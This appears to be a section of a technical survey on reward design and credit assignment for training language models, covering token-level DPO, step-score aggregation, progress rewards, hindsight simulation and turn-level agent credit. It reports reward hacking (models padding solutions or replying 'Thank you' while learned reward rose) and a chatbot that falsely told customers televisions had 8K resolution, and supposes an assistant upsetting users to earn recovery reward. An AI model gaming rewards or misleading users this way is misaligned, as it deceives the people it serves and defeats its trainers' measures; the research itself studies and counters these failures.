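Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a widely used method that trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its original derivation treats a response as one action. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derived the same method for individual tokens, assuming that both responses answer the same prompt and run to their end, after which there is no more reward.

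In this special case, partial return and regret predict the same choices. If nothing after the answer matters, the additive formula has no future effects to leave out.

The derivation resembles the one for Contrastive Preference Learning, except that the model pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the version it started from. If $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty, the best policy satisfies

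$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

The right side is the token's reward plus a shaping term. When we add it up over a complete answer, every value cancels except the value of the prompt, which is the same for both answers. The probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is therefore

$$\mathrm{logistic}\Big(\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi^*(a^1_t \mid s^1_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^1_t \mid s^1_t)} - \beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi^*(a^2_t \mid s^2_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^2_t \mid s^2_t)}\Big).$$

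DPO trains the language model to make the observed choices probable under this formula. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and each answer has two tokens. For the preferred answer, the model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and the reference model gives them 0.3 and 0.5. For the rejected answer, the model gives 0.2 and 0.4, and the reference model gives 0.4 and 0.4. The preferred answer is now twice as likely as under the reference model and the rejected answer is half as likely, so the predicted probability of the person's choice is 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8.

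Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can represent any per-token reward up to potential-based shaping. To test the token scores in practice, they took a summary of a post about a $38,000 job offer and changed it to mention $250,000 and a management position. A model trained with DPO gave the changed words lower scores and scored the rest about the same, although its training labels covered only whole summaries. This result is encouraging, but it rests on a few examples from one small model.

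They also found that search could exploit errors in the learned scores, even though the dynamics were known exactly. Searching over five candidate continuations at a time raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the reference summaries by 10 to 15 percentage points, but searching more widely produced much longer summaries that GPT-4 preferred less often.

The cancellation works only if the action determines the next state. If a user replies between two responses, the value of the next state also depends on that reply, so the sum keeps a term for good or bad luck. Rafailov and colleagues leave extending DPO to whole conversations to future work.

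### Adding step scores or taking the lowest

The networks that score the steps of mathematical solutions learn from labels for single steps, so they do not have to infer step scores from comparisons of whole segments. But the reinforcement learning algorithm still adds up the scores, and both Cheng and colleagues and Gao and colleagues found that models exploited the sum.

Under the usual rule with no discount, a step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later scores. Cheng and colleagues instead assign the solution's lowest score as credit to every step up to and including the one that received it, and 0 to later steps.

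| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans the solution | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Makes an error in a calculation | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Finishes with the wrong number | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

If we ignore the comparison with other solutions, training makes a step more likely when its credit is positive. Training on the sum therefore makes planning more likely and calculating less likely. Writing the plan twice raises the sum from 0.6 to 1.5 but leaves the minimum at −0.6.

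To apply the minimum without changing the rest of the algorithm, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i.$$

With their setting of $T = 0.1$, the calculation error in the example has a weight of 0.9999, so the sum of the new scores is almost exactly −0.6.

The experiments used three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. When step scores were summed, one of the 7-billion-parameter models collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 its average benchmark score had dropped from 39.5 to about 30. With the minimum step score instead, the same model reached 49.3. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, and all results that involve step scores use the minimum. In the last column, the model also received a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems.

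| Model | Before training | Step scores only | Final answers only | Step scores and some final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Training with step scores reached the same accuracy as training on final answers in about 30% as many training steps. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the advantage of combining the two is less certain than it appears in the table, because nearly all of it came from one benchmark, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5.

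The benchmark scores also come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't show what happened later in training. With step scores alone, the share of correct answers fell sharply at training step 270 while the learned reward kept rising. The model had begun to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", or nothing at all. Using the minimum step score prevents a model from making up for a bad step with good ones, but it doesn't require the model to attempt the hard steps. In the example, planning and then stopping has a minimum of 0.9, which is higher than the −0.6 for trying and making a mistake.

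This problem is similar to the one in the example of the car about to hit the wall. The scoring network receives only the text up to the current step, so its score for "Thank you" cannot depend on whether a solution follows. Rewarding some correct final answers solved the problem in these experiments because it added information about how the solution ended.

Averaging the step scores limits the total but still lets good steps offset bad ones. The three scores above average 0.2, and a second copy of the plan raises the average to 0.375. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) compares using the average with using the minimum step score when training a model on medical questions. With the minimum, accuracy rose 8.5 percentage points above the untrained model's. With the average, it eventually fell to 0.9 points below the untrained model's, even as the learned reward approached 1.

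Others penalise the padding directly. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models often repeat early steps known to earn partial credit, and subtracts 0.3 from the reward if a solution goes in circles without reaching the answer. Such a penalty works only for patterns the designer has thought of. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains step scorers on a principle similar to the minimum, but still lists using them in reinforcement learning as an open problem because models exploit them.

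### Scoring progress towards a correct answer

When a model learns by trial and error, taking the minimum means that a solution in which the model detects and corrects a mistake still gets the mistake's low score. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that step scores should not measure correctness at all, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer. Their method scores each step by how much it changes the chance of eventually reaching the right answer.

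Suppose this chance is 0.4 at the start. The model restates the question, which leaves the chance at 0.4, then finds a good approach, which raises it to 0.7, and then makes an error, which lowers it to 0.2. If each step's score is the chance after that step, the scores add up to 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.3, and every further restatement at the start would add 0.4. If each step's score is the change in the chance, the scores are 0, 0.3 and −0.5, and restating the question adds nothing. Their total is the final chance minus the initial one, however many steps the model writes.

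The chance of success depends on which model continues the solution. Setlur and colleagues show that if it is the model being trained, progress scores add nothing to the reward for a correct answer, because the training algorithm already computes them. They therefore use a different model, called the prover. A very strong prover doesn't help, since it can solve the problem from almost any point and gives every step a score near 0. When they used a strong prover's chance of success as the reward, instead of the change in that chance, the trained models only rephrased the question.

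They suggest using the best of several attempts by the model as the prover. Suppose one step leaves the model with a 10% chance of success and another with 20%. With four attempts, the chances of at least one success are 34% and 59%, so the gap between the steps grows from 10 points to 25. With 32 attempts, the chances are 97% and almost 100%, and the gap shrinks to about 3 points. In tests where a model searched over partial solutions, four attempts worked best.

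Setlur and colleagues added these progress scores to the usual outcome reward and trained models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Accuracy was more than 7 percentage points higher than with the outcome reward alone, and the smaller model reached the same accuracy with about a sixth as much training. The smaller model was the better prover for both, although the models being trained soon outperformed it.

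Taking the minimum of the step scores and scoring each step by how much it changes the chance of success both solve the same problem with adding up step scores. The second method can reward a good step in a failed solution and a recovery after a mistake, but it requires estimating the chance of success, which is much easier when a program can check the final answer.

### Judging advice before its consequences are known

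Outside mathematics, the value of a response often depends on what the person does with it. Someone who rates shopping advice before buying anything has to predict whether the product will suit them, and the chatbot's claims can influence that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on such ratings encourages a chatbot to create false expectations.

Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows the judge a likely outcome before asking for a rating. In the main experiment, a simulated customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and talked to a chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot could see all the product details. With immediate feedback, the judge compared two conversations as soon as the customer had decided. With hindsight feedback, the judge first learned whether the chosen product met the requirement.

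A language model played both the customer and the judge, and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each task. The customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid, so paying $800 when $600 would have been enough gives 0.75. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero. One chatbot told the customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight feedback, both satisfaction and utility rose.

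The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, half with each version. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding, and again after buyers had learned whether their product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret in the everyday sense.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
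|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row matters most for the regret account of fine-tuning. Before they knew the outcome, people liked the two chatbots about equally, so their ratings lacked the information about later consequences that an advantage should contain. These people depended on the chatbot for facts, and judges who know the subject may do better.

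Marklund and Van Roy's method tries to separate a judge's forecast from the reward after the judgment is made. Liang and colleagues instead replace the forecast with simulated outcomes, in effect extending the segment to include what follows. They prove that this generally reduces the problem even if the simulation relies on the AI's own model of the world, provided it doesn't use what the chatbot told the customer. The chatbot then gains nothing by exaggerating. But each task involved one purchase and one clear requirement, and the researchers expect longer chains of consequences to need a more adaptive simulation. The people in the study also supplied no training labels, so the study shows how they responded to the chatbots but not how well hindsight feedback from people would work.

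### Turn-level rewards for agents

Much of the work in 2026 concerns agents that search the web or operate software over many turns. A program usually checks the final result, so the training algorithm has to divide one reward among the turns. According to *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026), most current methods derive each step's credit from the outcomes of a group of attempts at the same task. The paper proposes adding a separate model's judgement of each step.

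Dividing the reward more precisely may not help. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, trained a customer service agent that had to make five to eight tool calls to complete a task. To exchange a product, for example, it had to look up the customer, find the order and find a replacement before recording the exchange. A program measured progress by checking the database, which lookups don't change. In 98% of attempts, all the measured progress occurred on a single turn.

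The researchers updated copies of the same model once, using the same recorded attempts but different training signals. The scores show the agents' performance on held-out tasks, averaged over five runs (four for the last row).

| Training signal | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.522 |
| Success or failure | 0.484 |
| Partial progress, credited equally to every turn | 0.563 |
| Partial progress, credited to the turns that changed the database | 0.510 |
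| Partial progress, credited to random turns | 0.513 |

Crediting the turns where progress appeared was no better than crediting random turns, and both methods left most of the necessary turns without credit. In a synthetic task with dependent steps, targeted credit did better than equal credit only when the program could check about 80% of the necessary steps. The results for real agents cover only one update, so they don't show how the methods would compare after full training.

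A change in measured progress avoids rewarding an agent for waiting, but here the measure missed the value of information. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use a measure that includes it. They train agents to answer difficult questions by searching through documents. After each tool call, a fixed copy of the original model calculates how probable the correct answer is, given everything the agent has found. Let $d_k$ be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ calls, plus a small constant. The credit for the next call is

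$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

Suppose $d$ starts at 2, stays at 2 after a useless search, falls to 1 when the agent opens a relevant page, and falls to 0.5 when it finds a second one. The credits are 0, 0.69 and 0.69, which add up to log(2/0.5) = 1.39. More useless searches would not change the total.

A search that finds a link often helps only once the agent opens the page, so Tao and colleagues give each call a weighted average of its own credit and the credit of the next two calls. The total credit then no longer depends only on the start and end. They add this averaged credit to the usual reward for a correct answer.

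Averaged over four benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 13.4 before training, 29.5 after training on final answers alone and 34.0 when turn-level credit was added. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 16.7, 32.5 and 38.1 in the same conditions. On one benchmark, looking too far ahead hurt the smaller model, which scored 35.6 with the chosen setting, 30.0 with no turn-level credit and 28.9 with the longest lookahead. Most of these comparisons rest on single training runs, and the method requires the designer to already have a short correct answer.

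These gains do not contradict the results of Zhou and colleagues, whose targeted credit only redistributed the final reward. Tao and colleagues added new information about the value of looking things up, and they still rewarded every turn for the outcome.

The way an algorithm averages credit across attempts can also affect what a model learns. Suppose a successful attempt has five turns with a credit of 1 each and a failed one has 15 turns with a credit of −1 each. Averaging over all 20 turns gives −0.5, but averaging within each attempt first gives 0. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) reports a similar effect with real agents, whose failed attempts tend to be longer. The total credit for using tools was negative in 80.8% of training batches when the algorithm averaged over tokens, compared with 8.2% when it averaged over attempts. Averaging over tokens can therefore discourage tool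 use simply because failed attempts contain more of it.

Conversation is harder, because there is often no correct answer to measure progress against. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for responding to people's emotions, uses a simulated user whose emotional state and relationship with the assistant change after every reply. The assistant is rewarded for those changes. An assistant rewarded for improvement has no reason to prolong a conversation with a user who already feels better. But it might learn to upset the user first if the reward for the recovery were larger than the penalty for the harm.
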